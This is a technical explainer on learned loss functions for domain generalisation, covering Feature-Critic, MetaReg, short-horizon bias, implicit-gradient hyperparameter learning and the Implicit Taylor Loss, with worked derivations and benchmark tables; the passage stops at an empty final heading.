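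Both designs return the same number whatever the order of the images. For example, two images with features $(1,2)$ and $(3,0)$ give $F^{\top}F=\begin{pmatrix}10&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}$ whichever comes first. The order within a batch is random, so a network that took all $M \times H$ numbers in sequence could return different losses for the same images after a reshuffle, and it could fit meaningless patterns in the order.

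Li and colleagues require only two things of a learned loss. Its input must depend on the extractor's weights $\theta$, as features do, because otherwise the loss would provide no gradient for training $\theta$. Its output must also be non-negative, so the loss is bounded below, unlike MetaReg's penalty.

Taking features as input also keeps the critic small. A MetaReg penalty on all of ResNet-18 would need roughly 11 million coefficients. ResNet-18 produces only 512 features, so an averaged critic with, say, 100 units in its first layer needs 51,200 weights there. The covariance critic is much larger because its input has $512^2$, or 262,144, entries. The same first layer would need 26 million weights, more than twice as many as ResNet-18 itself. Li and colleagues used the covariance critic only on Rotated MNIST, where the network is small.

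### One training step

With sketches as the target in PACS, one iteration goes as follows.

1. Pick cartoons, for example, as the virtual test domain, and draw a batch from each source domain.
2. On the photographs and paintings, compute the cross-entropy $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ and the critic's loss $h_\omega$. Form two trial versions of the extractor. One takes a step on the cross-entropy alone, and the other also follows the critic:

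$$\theta_{\mathrm{old}}=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta),\qquad \theta_{\mathrm{new}}=\theta_{\mathrm{old}}-\alpha\nabla_\theta h_\omega(\theta)$$

3. Measure the cross-entropy $L_{\mathrm{val}}$ of both versions on the cartoons, and compute the meta-loss:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{meta}}=\tanh\big(L_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta_{\mathrm{new}})-L_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta_{\mathrm{old}})\big)$$

4. Discard both trial versions and update the extractor, the classifier and the critic from where they stood, with step size $\eta$:

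$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\nabla_\theta\big(L_{\mathrm{CE}}+h_\omega\big),\qquad \phi\leftarrow\phi-\eta\nabla_\phi L_{\mathrm{CE}},\qquad \omega\leftarrow\omega-\eta\nabla_\omega\ell_{\mathrm{meta}}$$

A negative meta-loss means the critic's loss improved the extractor's performance on the cartoons. The cartoon error updates only the critic, which then affects the extractor from the next iteration onwards, whereas MLDG would use that error to update the network directly. Because the critic can scale its own output, there is no separate weight $\lambda$ to choose.

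When the source domains have different labels, computing the virtual test error requires the virtual test domain's own classifier. That classifier was trained in other iterations, when its domain was on the training side, and the extractor trained on the same images in those iterations. The instructions released with the code for *Feature Critic* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019) also tell users to load a network already trained on the pooled sources before starting the critic, so the network has trained on the virtual test domain from the outset. The meta-loss therefore measures whether a step on some domains helps on another domain already used in training, which is a weaker test than using an unseen domain.

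### The baseline and the tanh

The formula for the meta-loss above follows the version in Li and colleagues' conference slides. The paper's printed equation closes a bracket too early, so that the tanh covers only the error of $\theta_{\mathrm{new}}$. The difference is large in practice, as the derivative shows. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between the two errors. Since $\theta_{\mathrm{old}}$ does not depend on the critic,

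$$\frac{d\ell_{\mathrm{meta}}}{d\omega}=\big(1-\tanh^2\Delta\big)\,\frac{dL_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta_{\mathrm{new}})}{d\omega}$$

The baseline, $L_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta_{\mathrm{old}})$, affects only the factor that scales the critic's gradient. For a typical small step with $\Delta=0.1$, the factor is 0.99, so the tanh changes the gradient very little. The factor falls to 0.42 at $\Delta=1$ and 0.01 at $\Delta=3$, which keeps one extreme step from changing the critic much. Without the baseline, the factor would depend on the validation loss itself. A classifier that guesses among ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of 6.9, which would make the factor about four millionths, and the critic would hardly learn.

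Li and colleagues say that the baseline stabilises the gradient and liken the tanh to diminishing marginal utility. The likeness makes sense when an iteration has two virtual test domains, because the meta-loss then adds one tanh term for each. Suppose one setting of the critic lowers both errors by 0.3, while another lowers the first by 1.5 and raises the second by 0.5. The plain sum of the changes is lower, and so better, for the uneven setting ($-1.0$ against $-0.6$). With the tanh, the sum is lower for the even setting ($-0.58$ against $-0.44$). Changes of this size should be rare after a single gradient step, so the effect is probably small for most of training.

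### The one-step hypergradient

It remains to find how the virtual test error depends on $\omega$. The critic enters $\theta_{\mathrm{new}}$ only through its last term, so

$$\frac{\partial\theta_{\mathrm{new}}}{\partial\omega}=-\alpha\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\omega}\nabla_\theta h_\omega(\theta)$$

Let $v=\nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta_{\mathrm{new}})$ be the gradient of the virtual test error at the new weights. The chain rule gives

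$$\frac{dL_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta_{\mathrm{new}})}{d\omega}=-\alpha\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\omega}\big(\nabla_\theta h_\omega(\theta)\cdot v\big)$$

with $v$ held constant. Descending this hypergradient increases the dot product between the critic's gradient and $v$. The extractor steps against the critic's gradient, so the more closely the two agree, the more the step reduces the virtual test error. MLDG also rewards agreement between gradients, but it does so by moving the network to weights where the gradients of different domains agree. Feature-Critic instead changes the loss until its gradient agrees with that of the held-out domain.

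Using a single step requires much less computation. In MetaReg's recursion for $l$ steps, the second derivatives of the task loss multiply the previous step's $J_{t-1}$, which is zero at the start, so these derivatives drop out when there is only one step. Software still has to differentiate the critic's gradient once more, through the extractor, but it can do this for the single number $\nabla_\theta h_\omega\cdot v$ without building a matrix. However, the critic learns only from its immediate effect, which its inventors later called myopic.

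A small example shows the direction of the update. An extractor multiplies two inputs, one for shape and one for colour, by the weights $\theta_s$ and $\theta_c$. The inputs and weights all equal 1, so the features are $s=1$ and $c=1$. The critic, $\omega_s s^2+\omega_c c^2$, penalises each feature separately, and $\alpha=0.1$. The gradient of the error on the virtual test domain is $v=(-0.2,\,0.5)$, so relying more on shape would lower the error and relying more on colour would raise it.

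| | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's gradient for this weight | $2\omega_s$ | $2\omega_c$ |
| Change in $\theta_{\mathrm{new}}$ per unit of $\omega$ | $-0.2$ | $-0.2$ |
| Virtual test gradient $v$ | $-0.2$ | $0.5$ |
| Hypergradient, before the tanh factor | $+0.04$ | $-0.1$ |

Gradient descent moves each coefficient against its hypergradient, so the penalty on shape falls and the penalty on colour rises. If both coefficients start at 0.5, the critic shrinks both weights by 0.1, which changes the virtual test error by about $0.02-0.05=-0.03$. The tanh factor is then 0.999, so it makes no practical difference. An update with a step size of 1 changes the coefficients to about 0.46 for shape and 0.6 for colour. The critic's next step from the same weights would change the error by about $-0.042$.

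The penalty on colour rises even if colour predicts the class well in the photographs and paintings. Cross-entropy on those two domains would then encourage the extractor to keep colour, and the balance between the two losses determines how much it keeps. The real critic is more flexible than the one in this example, since its gradient can differ from one region of feature space to another.

### The test on Visual Decathlon

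Li and colleagues' main experiment is the heterogeneous test on Visual Decathlon, with six source datasets and four targets. The sources contain more than 1.39 million images, shrunk to 72 pixels. All methods start from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, freeze its first four blocks and update the rest. Each iteration uses four random sources as virtual training domains and the other two as virtual test domains. After training, a support vector machine (SVM), a standard shallow classifier, is fitted to the frozen features.

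The table gives SVM accuracy in per cent, with the benchmark's own score in the last row. Reptile is a 2018 few-shot learning method with no learned loss, and its update resembles Fish's.

| Target | ImageNet features | Pooled training | MetaReg on whole extractor | MetaReg on last layer | Reptile | Feature-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 16.62 | 19.56 | 20.91 | 18.18 | 19.62 | 20.94 |
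| Textures | 41.70 | 36.49 | 32.34 | 35.69 | 37.39 | 38.88 |
| Flowers | 51.57 | 58.04 | 35.49 | 53.04 | 58.26 | 58.53 |
| Human actions | 44.93 | 46.98 | 47.34 | 48.10 | 49.85 | 50.82 |
| Average | 38.71 | 40.27 | 34.02 | 38.75 | 41.28 | 42.29 |
| Decathlon score | 308 | 290 | 269 | 296 | 324 | 344 |

Feature-Critic gains 2.0 points over pooled training, and Reptile gains half as much. Feature-Critic's gain is largest on human actions and only half a point on flowers. Li and colleagues report no repeated training runs for this test, so the size of the gain is uncertain. *Learning an Explicit Hyperparameter Prediction Function Conditioned on Tasks* (2021) reran the released code and found a gain of 1.35 points. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the most similar training images, Feature-Critic scored 34.96%, compared with 32.52% for pooled training and 31.83% for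 ImageNet features.

On textures, the original ImageNet features beat every method that trained further on the six sources. Feature-Critic scored 2.8 points lower with an SVM and 4.6 points lower with nearest neighbours, though pooled training did worse. Images of street numbers, traffic signs and handwritten characters probably contain little that helps a network recognise surfaces such as bubbles and marble, and training on them can overwrite features learned from ImageNet.

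Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried a simpler remedy in *Episodic Training for Domain Generalization*, on a smaller version of the same test. They started from ImageNet weights, trained on the five other sources, and then joined the new features to the original ImageNet ones. With ordinary pooled training, the joined features reached 37.7% on textures, compared with 35.2% for ImageNet features alone and 31.5% when ImageNet was a sixth source. The average over the four targets rose from 35.1% with six sources to 38.7% with joined features, a larger difference than the critic made. Part of this may come from a fixed training time, which they think was too short for six sources. The scores are not comparable with those in the table, because this test used smaller images and untuned SVMs. ImageNet features could also be joined to those of a Feature-Critic extractor, but the 2019 feature-critic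 paper does not include that comparison.

#### Fewer labelled target images

Fixed features are most attractive when the target has too few labelled images to retrain a network, so Li and colleagues repeated the test using only parts of the target's training data. The table gives SVM accuracy.

| Share of target training data | ImageNet features | Pooled training | Reptile | Feature-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
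| 10% | 20.01 | 18.27 | 20.10 | 19.58 |
| 25% | 24.96 | 30.10 | 27.97 | 30.97 |
| 50% | 31.08 | 34.63 | 35.00 | 36.75 |
| 100% | 38.71 | 40.27 | 41.28 | 42.29 |

Feature-Critic beats pooled training by 0.9 to 2.1 points at every data size. With a tenth of the data, Reptile and the unmodified ImageNet features both do slightly better than Feature-Critic, although Li and colleagues describe its advantage over the alternatives as consistent. With nearest neighbours, Feature-Critic leads at all four sizes.

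Further tests used nearest neighbours with 3, 5, 8 and 10 labelled images per class. Averaged over the four settings, Feature-Critic scored 20.21%, Reptile 19.61% and pooled training 18.92%. Reptile was slightly ahead with five images. The standard deviation between test runs was one to two percentage points, about as large as the gains.

#### MetaReg applied to the extractor

To include MetaReg in this test, Li and colleagues applied its penalty to the extractor's weights. Penalizing the whole extractor lowered average accuracy to 34.02%, more than six points below pooled training. Most of the drop came from flowers, where accuracy fell from 58.04% to 35.49%. On aircraft, MetaReg did almost as well as Feature-Critic, so the penalty had not ruined the extractor for every dataset. Penalizing only the extractor's last layer raised the average to 38.75%, still below pooled training.

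The result fits Li and colleagues' argument that a coefficient for every weight makes the loss hard to optimise and prone to overfitting. In Balaji and colleagues' experiments, penalising up to three fully connected layers of AlexNet had helped, so these problems seem to begin deeper in the network. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using features instead of weights, because MetaReg's loss is a weighted sum while the feature-critic's is a neural network, and Balaji and colleagues had not designed or tuned their penalty for this use.

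### Rotated MNIST and PACS

On Rotated MNIST, Li and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers and 100 images of each digit, rotated to six angles. They repeated every experiment ten times, and the table gives the mean accuracies.

| Held-out angle | Pooled training | Averaged critic | Covariance critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 86.42 | 89.23 | 87.04 |
| 15° | 98.61 | 99.68 | 99.53 |
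| 30° | 99.19 | 99.20 | 99.41 |
| 45° | 98.22 | 99.24 | 99.52 |
| 60° | 99.48 | 99.53 | 99.23 |
| 75° | 88.92 | 91.44 | 91.52 |
| Average | 95.14 | 96.39 | 96.04 |

The averaged critic gains 1.25 points, and about 70% of that comes from the two extreme angles. The four middle angles lie between angles in the training data, so there is little left to improve. At 0° and 75° the network has to extrapolate, which is closer to the problem domain generalisation is meant to solve. The gains at these two angles are well above the standard deviations, which are between 0.2 and 0.5 points. Reptile averaged 95.15% and MetaReg 94.97%, neither meaningfully different from pooled training.

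However, all six domains contain the same 1,000 digits, so the experiment measures robustness to rotation for familiar digits, not how well the features would work on new handwriting at a new angle.

Each domain in PACS has its own pictures as well as its own style, and is divided into training, validation and test images. Some papers train only on the training images, while Balaji and colleagues also trained on the validation images. Li and colleagues ran AlexNet with the averaged critic both ways. In the table, "larger" means the validation images were included.

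| Target | Pooled training | Feature-Critic | Pooled, larger | MetaReg, larger | Feature-Critic, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art paintings | 63.3 | 64.4 | 63.77 | 69.82 | 64.89 |
| Cartoons | 66.3 | 68.6 | 66.77 | 70.35 | 71.72 |
| Photographs | 88.6 | 90.1 | 88.62 | 91.07 | 89.94 |
| Sketches | 56.5 | 58.4 | 57.27 | 59.26 | 61.85 |
| Average | 68.7 | 70.4 | 69.11 | 72.62 | 72.10 |

When trained on the training images alone, Feature-Critic beats pooled training on every target, by 1.7 points on average. It leads MLDG (70.0%) and MetaReg (69.9%) by much less. Adding the validation images increases its gain over pooled training to 3.0 points, but MetaReg then beats it by half a point.

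That half-point difference depends entirely on paintings, where MetaReg leads by almost five points. The MetaReg figures are those reported by Balaji and colleagues, and the later rerun scored lower. Paintings account for more than half of that shortfall, with MetaReg scoring only 63.5% on them in the rerun. Neither set of PACS results includes the spread over repeated runs, so these numbers do not settle the ranking of Feature-Critic, MLDG and MetaReg.

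### What happens to the critic during training

Li and colleagues plotted the three losses during training on Rotated MNIST. The cross-entropy falls to zero. The critic's loss fluctuates early and then settles at a small value. The meta-loss starts above zero, drops below it and then returns to zero.

In the first phase, the critic's weights are random, so it pushes the features in random directions and makes the virtual test error worse. In the second, $\omega$ has improved and the critic's step begins to help. For the last phase, Li and colleagues propose that the critic no longer helps because all of its knowledge has passed into the extractor. That is possible, but a meta-loss of zero only means that $\theta_{\mathrm{new}}$ and $\theta_{\mathrm{old}}$ perform equally well on the virtual test domain, which can happen for at least two other reasons.

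One possibility is that the critic's output barely changes with the features. When softplus returns a value $u$, its slope is $1-e^{-u}$, so at an output of 0.01 the slope is also about 0.01. A critic whose loss has settled near zero therefore passes very little gradient to the extractor, unless the critic's earlier layers have become very steep. The two trial versions of the extractor are then nearly identical, whatever the critic has learned. The small slope also weakens the hypergradient, so further training would have difficulty correcting the problem.

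The other is that almost no virtual test error remains to reduce. Each of the five source angles serves as a virtual training domain in some iterations, and by the end of training the network classifies all of them almost perfectly. Its error on a virtual test domain is then close to zero with or without the critic. The extractor might still do badly on the real target, but the meta-loss doesn't measure that error.

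The same curve also appears without distribution shift. In 2020, most of the same researchers applied the method to reinforcement learning, where a network learns to act by trial and error. In *Online Meta-Critic Learning for Off-Policy Actor-Critic Methods*, Zhou, Li and colleagues trained the learned loss on one batch of experience and tested it on another from the same task. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, the meta-loss again fell below zero and then returned to zero. They add that the learned loss's early effect can still matter later because it changes the path of training. If so, the critic may no longer be needed after the middle of a run, and one could check this by removing it then and comparing the final accuracy with that of a full run.

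### Missing ablations

The 2019 paper compares the averaged critic with the covariance critic, but only on Rotated MNIST. It also uses the adapted MetaReg to compare a loss computed from features with one computed from weights. It does not compare the learned critic with an ordinary penalty on the features, such as the sum of their squares, or with a critic that keeps its random initial weights. Balaji and colleagues ran the equivalent check for MetaReg and found that a plain L1 penalty had no effect. The positive meta-loss at the start of training suggests that a random critic would not help either, at least over a single step, but a sensible fixed penalty might.

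Li and colleagues also did not try a critic whose virtual test images come from the same domains as its virtual training images. Without that comparison, one can't tell whether the gains come from simulated shift or whether any held-out data would produce them. The second explanation is a real possibility because, in the reinforcement learning experiments, the learned loss improved most of the controllers without a held-out domain.

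The experiments also lack a control in which the pooled network trains for longer. The critic's 30,000 iterations on Visual Decathlon and 45,000 on PACS appear to come on top of those that produced the pooled network, so some of the improvement could come from the additional training. Extra training from the same starting point can improve results when it uses the data differently. Wang, Li and Kot (2020), in *Heterogeneous Domain Generalization via Domain Mixup*, reached 44.25% on Visual Decathlon by blending images from all six sources, with no learned loss.

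Zhou and colleagues ran several of these checks in reinforcement learning. On a simulated two-legged walker, the standard algorithm earned an average return of 6,399. The learned loss raised this to 7,165, but only to 6,456 without the baseline and the tanh. A MetaReg-style penalty on the weights gave 6,644, with a standard deviation of more than 1,800 over five runs. The large effect of the baseline and tanh may not carry over to image classification. The tanh takes effect when differences are large, and returns can be in the thousands, so differences between them can be far larger than differences in cross-entropy.

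They also gave the standard algorithms more gradient updates or larger networks, to match the extra computation the learned loss requires. Across seven tasks and three algorithms, the learned loss beat both alternatives in 20 of 21 cases. In one of those 20 cases, which involved training a simulated running robot with the DDPG algorithm, the additional updates alone produced about nine tenths of the improvement.

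## Can a loss be learned once and reused on new problems?

Li and colleagues train a new feature critic for every problem, alongside the network that uses it. It would be more convenient to learn a loss once on a small problem and then reuse it like cross-entropy, without virtual test domains or hypergradients.

The critic left at the end of a training run is poorly suited to reuse. Its first layer fits only extractors that output a particular number of features. A new network also needs a loss that works throughout training, and on Rotated MNIST the critic's output had settled near zero by the end of the run.

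Gao (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Meta-learning to Optimise*, calls the feature critic's training online because the loss and the network change together in one run. In offline training, a fresh network trains to convergence under the current loss before each update to the loss. Each update requires a whole training run, but the meta-loss reflects the result of that run and not just the next training step.

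### Short-horizon bias

Short-horizon bias is the error caused by measuring success in the outer problem after a few training steps when the real training run lasts thousands. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) named and analysed it in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. They studied learning rates and momentum, not losses.

An example with two weights shows the cause. Suppose the loss is steep in one weight (curvature 1) and nearly flat in the other (curvature 0.01). Random batches shift the steep weight's apparent minimum with variance 1, so this weight keeps jittering, and it jitters more at a larger learning rate. The flat weight has no noise but starts far from its minimum. The table gives the expected loss above the minimum for two learning rates.

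| Steps taken | Learning rate 0.5 | Learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.619 | 0.533 |
| 100 | 0.350 | 0.436 |

After 10 steps, 0.1 is better because it quickly settles the steep weight, but after 100 steps 0.5 is better because the flat weight has had time to move. Taking 90 steps at 0.5 and then 10 at 0.1 is better still, at 0.242, but a search that looks only 10 steps ahead would never find that schedule.

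Wu and colleagues ran a larger version with 1,000 weights and 250 steps. A schedule optimised for the final loss reached 4.25, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed setting and 63.86 for a schedule that minimised the loss one step ahead. Without noise, the one-step schedule did as well as the optimised one, and they proved that the same holds when the curvature and noise are equal in every direction. The bias therefore needs both noise and uneven curvature, which neural networks usually have. On MNIST, they fitted one schedule to a horizon of 100 steps and another to 20,000. After 20,000 steps, the training loss with the 100-step schedule was more than a thousand times larger, although the gap in classification error was smaller.

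The finding probably carries over to a loss that replaces cross-entropy. Under plain gradient descent, doubling a loss has the same effect as doubling the learning rate, so learning such a loss also means learning a learning rate. An auxiliary loss is less exposed to the bias because cross-entropy still provides most of the training signal. It is still unclear how much the bias harms a feature critic.

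### Four ways to train a loss

Developers can lengthen a short horizon, but the computing resources needed depend on the method. In the table, $P$ is the number of network weights, $H$ the number of loss parameters and $I$ the number of training steps.

| Method | Memory | Computation for one update of the loss | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Grows with $P+H$ | One training step and one extra differentiation | Counts only the immediate effect |
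| Unrolling | Grows with $PI+H$ | $I$ training steps, then a pass back through all of them | Shrinks as $I$ grows |
| Implicit gradient | Grows with $P+H$ | A full training run, then a short series of matrix-vector products | Small if training has converged and the series is long enough |
| Evolution | An ordinary training run for each candidate | Typically 5 to 50 full training runs | No horizon bias, but noisy |

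The memory figures for unrolling and the implicit gradient come from *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud, 2019), which developed the implicit method for large networks. Unrolling also has a forward version, which updates the derivatives during training and doesn't need to store the steps. Its memory use grows with $P$ times $H$, which rules it out for a neural critic but not for a loss with a dozen parameters.

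Evolutionary search needs no derivatives. The variant Gao tested, CMA-ES, draws several candidate losses from a normal distribution, trains a network with each, and moves the distribution towards the candidates that did best. It can escape a poor local optimum, but each training run takes a lot of compute and yields only a single score.

### The implicit gradient

When training has converged, a small change in the weights no longer lowers the training loss $L$, so its gradient is zero:

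$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta^*,\omega)=0$$

If $\omega$ changes slightly and the network trains to convergence again, the gradient is again zero at the new weights. Differentiating the equation with respect to $\omega$ therefore gives

$$\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial\theta^2}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\omega}+\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial\theta\,\partial\omega}=0
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\frac{d\theta^*}{d\omega}=-\Big[\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial\theta^2}\Big]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial\theta\,\partial\omega}$$

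The implicit function theorem gives the computationally demanding factor in the hypergradient from the final weights alone, so software can discard the intermediate training steps.

The difficulty is the inverse. The matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, has a row and a column for every weight, and inverting it exactly is out of the question for a modern network. Lorraine and colleagues replace the inverse with a Neumann series, the matrix version of the geometric series. For a Hessian $A$ and a small enough step size $\alpha$,

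$$A^{-1}=\alpha\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}(I-\alpha A)^j$$

Software starts with the gradient of the meta-loss, repeatedly multiplies it by $I-\alpha A$, and adds up the results. It never has to build the matrix because automatic differentiation can compute Hessian-vector products directly.

An example with one weight $\theta$ and quadratic losses shows the whole calculation. The training loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2+\tfrac12\omega\theta^2$, where the second term is a penalty with learned strength $\omega$, and the meta-loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-0.2)^2$. The initial value of $\omega$ is 1.

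1. Training converges to $\theta^*=1/(1+\omega)=0.5$.
2. The second derivative of the training loss is $1+\omega=2$, and the mixed derivative is $\theta^*=0.5$.
3. The theorem gives $d\theta^*/d\omega=-0.5/2=-0.25$.
4. The slope of the meta-loss at $\theta^*$ is $0.5-0.2=0.3$, so the hypergradient is $0.3\times(-0.25)=-0.075$.

A descent step of size 1 raises $\omega$ to 1.075. After retraining, the weight is 0.482 and the meta-loss has fallen from 0.0450 to 0.0397. Repeating the process leads to $\omega=4$, where the weight is exactly 0.2.

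With $\alpha=0.1$, truncating the Neumann series gives these approximations to the hypergradient:

| Terms in the series | Hypergradient | Share of the exact value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $-0.0150$ | 20% |
| 5 | $-0.0504$ | 67% |
| 15 | $-0.0724$ | 96% |
| All | $-0.0750$ | 100% |

Lorraine and colleagues show that using $i$ terms is equivalent to unrolling $i$ training steps around the converged weights, so the first row is the one-step approximation. Fifteen terms approximate the inverse well here, but with a second derivative of 0.02 instead of 2, they would recover only 3% of it. A truncated series therefore gives too little weight to flat directions, as short-horizon bias does.

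The theorem also assumes that the trained weights change smoothly with the loss around a single optimum. A large network has many optima, and a loss might help mainly by leading training to a different one. The implicit gradient cannot capture that benefit because it does not depend on the path training takes.

### How the Implicit Taylor Loss works

Gao, Gouk and colleagues (2022) used this approach to learn a reusable loss, the Implicit Taylor Loss (ITL), in *Loss Function Learning for Domain Generalization by Implicit Gradient*. ITL replaces cross-entropy in the inner problem of the general bilevel formulation and trains both the extractor and the classifier, so it is not an auxiliary loss. The meta-loss is still cross-entropy on the held-out domain.

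ITL takes the predicted probability $\hat y$ of a class and the label $y$, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With $u=\hat y-\omega_0$ and $v=y-\omega_1$, the loss for one class is

$$\ell_\omega=\omega_2u+\omega_3u^2+\omega_4u^3+\omega_5u^4+\omega_6uv+\omega_7uv^2+\omega_8u^2v+\omega_9u^3v+\omega_{10}uv^3+\omega_{11}u^2v^2$$

The total is the average over classes. The formula is a fourth-order polynomial with 12 parameters. It omits terms containing only the label, since those provide no gradient for the network. Because $y$ is always 0 or 1, the formula amounts to two curves, one applied to the correct class and the other to every wrong class.

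A polynomial this small can represent many loss shapes but has little capacity to overfit to one dataset. It also works with any network and any number of classes.

#### Training the loss on rotated digits

Gao learned the loss's parameters on Rotated MNIST, using a small fully connected network and treating each of the six rotations as a domain.

1. For each of the six rotations, create a network with fresh random weights and train it to convergence with the current loss on the other five.
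2. Measure each network's cross-entropy on the rotation left out of its training.
3. Compute the six hypergradients with the implicit function theorem and 15 terms of the Neumann series.
4. Combine the six hypergradients and take one step of size 0.01 on the 12 parameters.

For step 4, Gao found that gradient surgery worked better than averaging. Surgery takes pairs of gradients with a negative dot product and removes from each the part that opposes the other. Suppose one held-out rotation gives the gradient $(1,0)$ and another gives $(-1,1)$. Surgery changes them to $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(0,1)$, so a step along one no longer opposes the other.

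Gao made 200 such updates in eight hours on a single V100 graphics card. This required 1,200 complete training runs, which was feasible only because each took about 24 seconds. CMA-ES found fairly good losses early on, but its learning curve was noisier and its final accuracy on the held-out rotations was lower.

Training to convergence removes one source of short-horizon bias, but the truncated series may bring some of that bias back. ITL's networks were trained with a learning rate of 0.01, and Lorraine and colleagues' algorithm uses the learning rate as the series' step size. If Gao did the same, 15 terms would recover 14% of the exact inverse where the curvature is 1, and 1.5% where it is 0.1. Because this shortfall varies with curvature, it would change the direction of the updates as well as shorten them.

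#### The shape of the learned loss

Gao publishes the 12 numbers so that others can use the loss directly. However, the printed formula seems to be missing a minus sign, because the loss rises as the network gives the correct class a higher probability. Anyone copying the numbers would need to reverse the sign.

The corrected loss is almost linear in the probability of the correct class, whereas cross-entropy rises without limit as that probability approaches zero. This difference affects training through the gradient with respect to the network's score for the correct class (its output before conversion into a probability). The table shows the size of this gradient in a two-class problem, relative to its size at a probability of 0.5.

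| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | ITL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 1.80 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Cross-entropy gives the most influence to the images that the network gets most badly wrong, whereas ITL gives them very little and concentrates training on uncertain cases. This agrees with Gao's description of the plotted curve, which penalizes severe mistakes more softly and moderate ones more strongly. ITL may train slowly at first when there are hundreds of classes, because a new classifier gives each class a very low probability.

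### Results on larger images

Gao then froze the loss and used it to train ResNets pretrained on photographs, on datasets not used to learn the loss. On PACS with ResNet-18, average accuracy rose from 78.9% with cross-entropy to 84.4% with ITL.

| Loss | Art paintings | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.9 | 76.5 | 93.3 | 68.8 | 78.9 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 80.4 | 73.6 | 92.3 | 74.8 | 80.3 |
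| Symmetric, learned weights | 81.2 | 74.4 | 93.6 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| ITL | 83.9 | 78.9 | 94.8 | 80.1 | 84.4 |

Symmetric cross-entropy, a hand-designed loss for training data with wrong labels, adds a second cross-entropy term in which the prediction and the label swap places. For the third row, Gao kept this formula and used the implicit gradient to learn the weights of its two terms. Learning these weights alone added 1.8 points, so some of the benefit comes from the learning procedure rather than the polynomial.

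The 5.5-point gain over cross-entropy is much larger than the gains that MLDG, MetaReg and Feature-Critic achieved on PACS. Most of the 5.5 points come from sketches and paintings. The cross-entropy baseline is close to the 79.1% that Li and colleagues measured with the same network. But elsewhere in the thesis, Gao reports 81.5% for cross-entropy on PACS and the same 84.4% for ITL, which would reduce the gain to 2.9 points.

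ITL also works with other training methods, though the benefit may shrink. RSC, which hides the features that the classifier relies on most, scored 81.9% with cross-entropy in Gao's implementation and 82.7% with ITL. The 82.7% is lower than ITL's score without RSC.

#### DomainBed

The next test used ResNet-50 and DomainBed, which tunes every method by the same random search on source data. The comparison includes CORAL and SagNet, which trains networks to rely less on an image's style. The last column gives ITL's lead over the best of five other methods.

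| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | SagNet | ITL | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 0.3 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.8 | 77.8 | 78.9 | 0.1 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 86.2 | 86.3 | 86.4 | 0.1 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 47.6 | 48.6 | 51.0 | 2.4 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 68.7 | 68.1 | 69.3 | 0.6 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 41.5 | 40.3 | 41.6 | 0.1 |

ITL comes first on all six datasets, but on four of them its lead is 0.3 points or less. The clearest gain is on TerraIncognita, where accuracy rose at all four camera locations. The largest increase there, from 49.8% to 58.4%, is also the most uncertain, with standard deviations of about four points on both figures.

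On DomainNet, ITL changed average accuracy only slightly but had large effects on individual domains. It raised accuracy on clip art from 58.1% to 63.5% but lowered it on photographs from 59.6% to 53.2%. On PACS, the larger network scored 79.3% on sketches with either loss, so it did not show the 11-point improvement that ITL brought to ResNet-18.

#### Training on a single domain

Many domain generalisation methods need at least two source domains to compare. ITL needs several domains only to learn the loss, so Gao also trained on one domain at a time and tested on all the others in the same dataset.

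| Dataset | ERM | Mixup | SagNet | ITL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 64.08 | 59.01 | 61.78 | 62.17 |
| PACS | 51.85 | 54.92 | 53.00 | 56.54 |
| OfficeHome | 53.57 | 52.70 | 51.30 | 55.04 |
| TerraIncognita | 32.13 | 30.80 | 33.93 | 35.09 |

Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. ITL beats ERM by 1.5 to 4.7 points on three datasets but trails it by 1.9 points on VLCS. Gao, however, describes a clear lead over ERM in this setting.

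Most of these averages depend heavily on which domain supplies the training data. When Gao trained on PACS photographs, ITL raised the average on the other three domains from 34.9% to 53.3%, and accuracy on sketches rose from 16.6%, close to guessing, to 51.4%. But when the training data was sketches, ITL lowered the average from 29.4% to 21.3%. On VLCS, the deficit comes mostly from training on Caltech101, where ITL scored 44.7% against 54.4% for ERM. A single reusable loss can evidently be a bad choice for a particular source domain, and such cases can't be identified from the loss or its 12 parameters.

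#### Repeat runs

The search could have found one good loss by luck, so Gao repeated the entire procedure five times. The five losses averaged 69.03% on OfficeHome, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Learning the loss on rotated Japanese characters instead of digits gave 68.74%. Both figures are well above ERM's 66.5%, which suggests that the procedure reliably finds useful losses, at least for this dataset. The result with characters also shows that digits were not essential, although both training problems used the same kind of shift.

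### How strong is the evidence?

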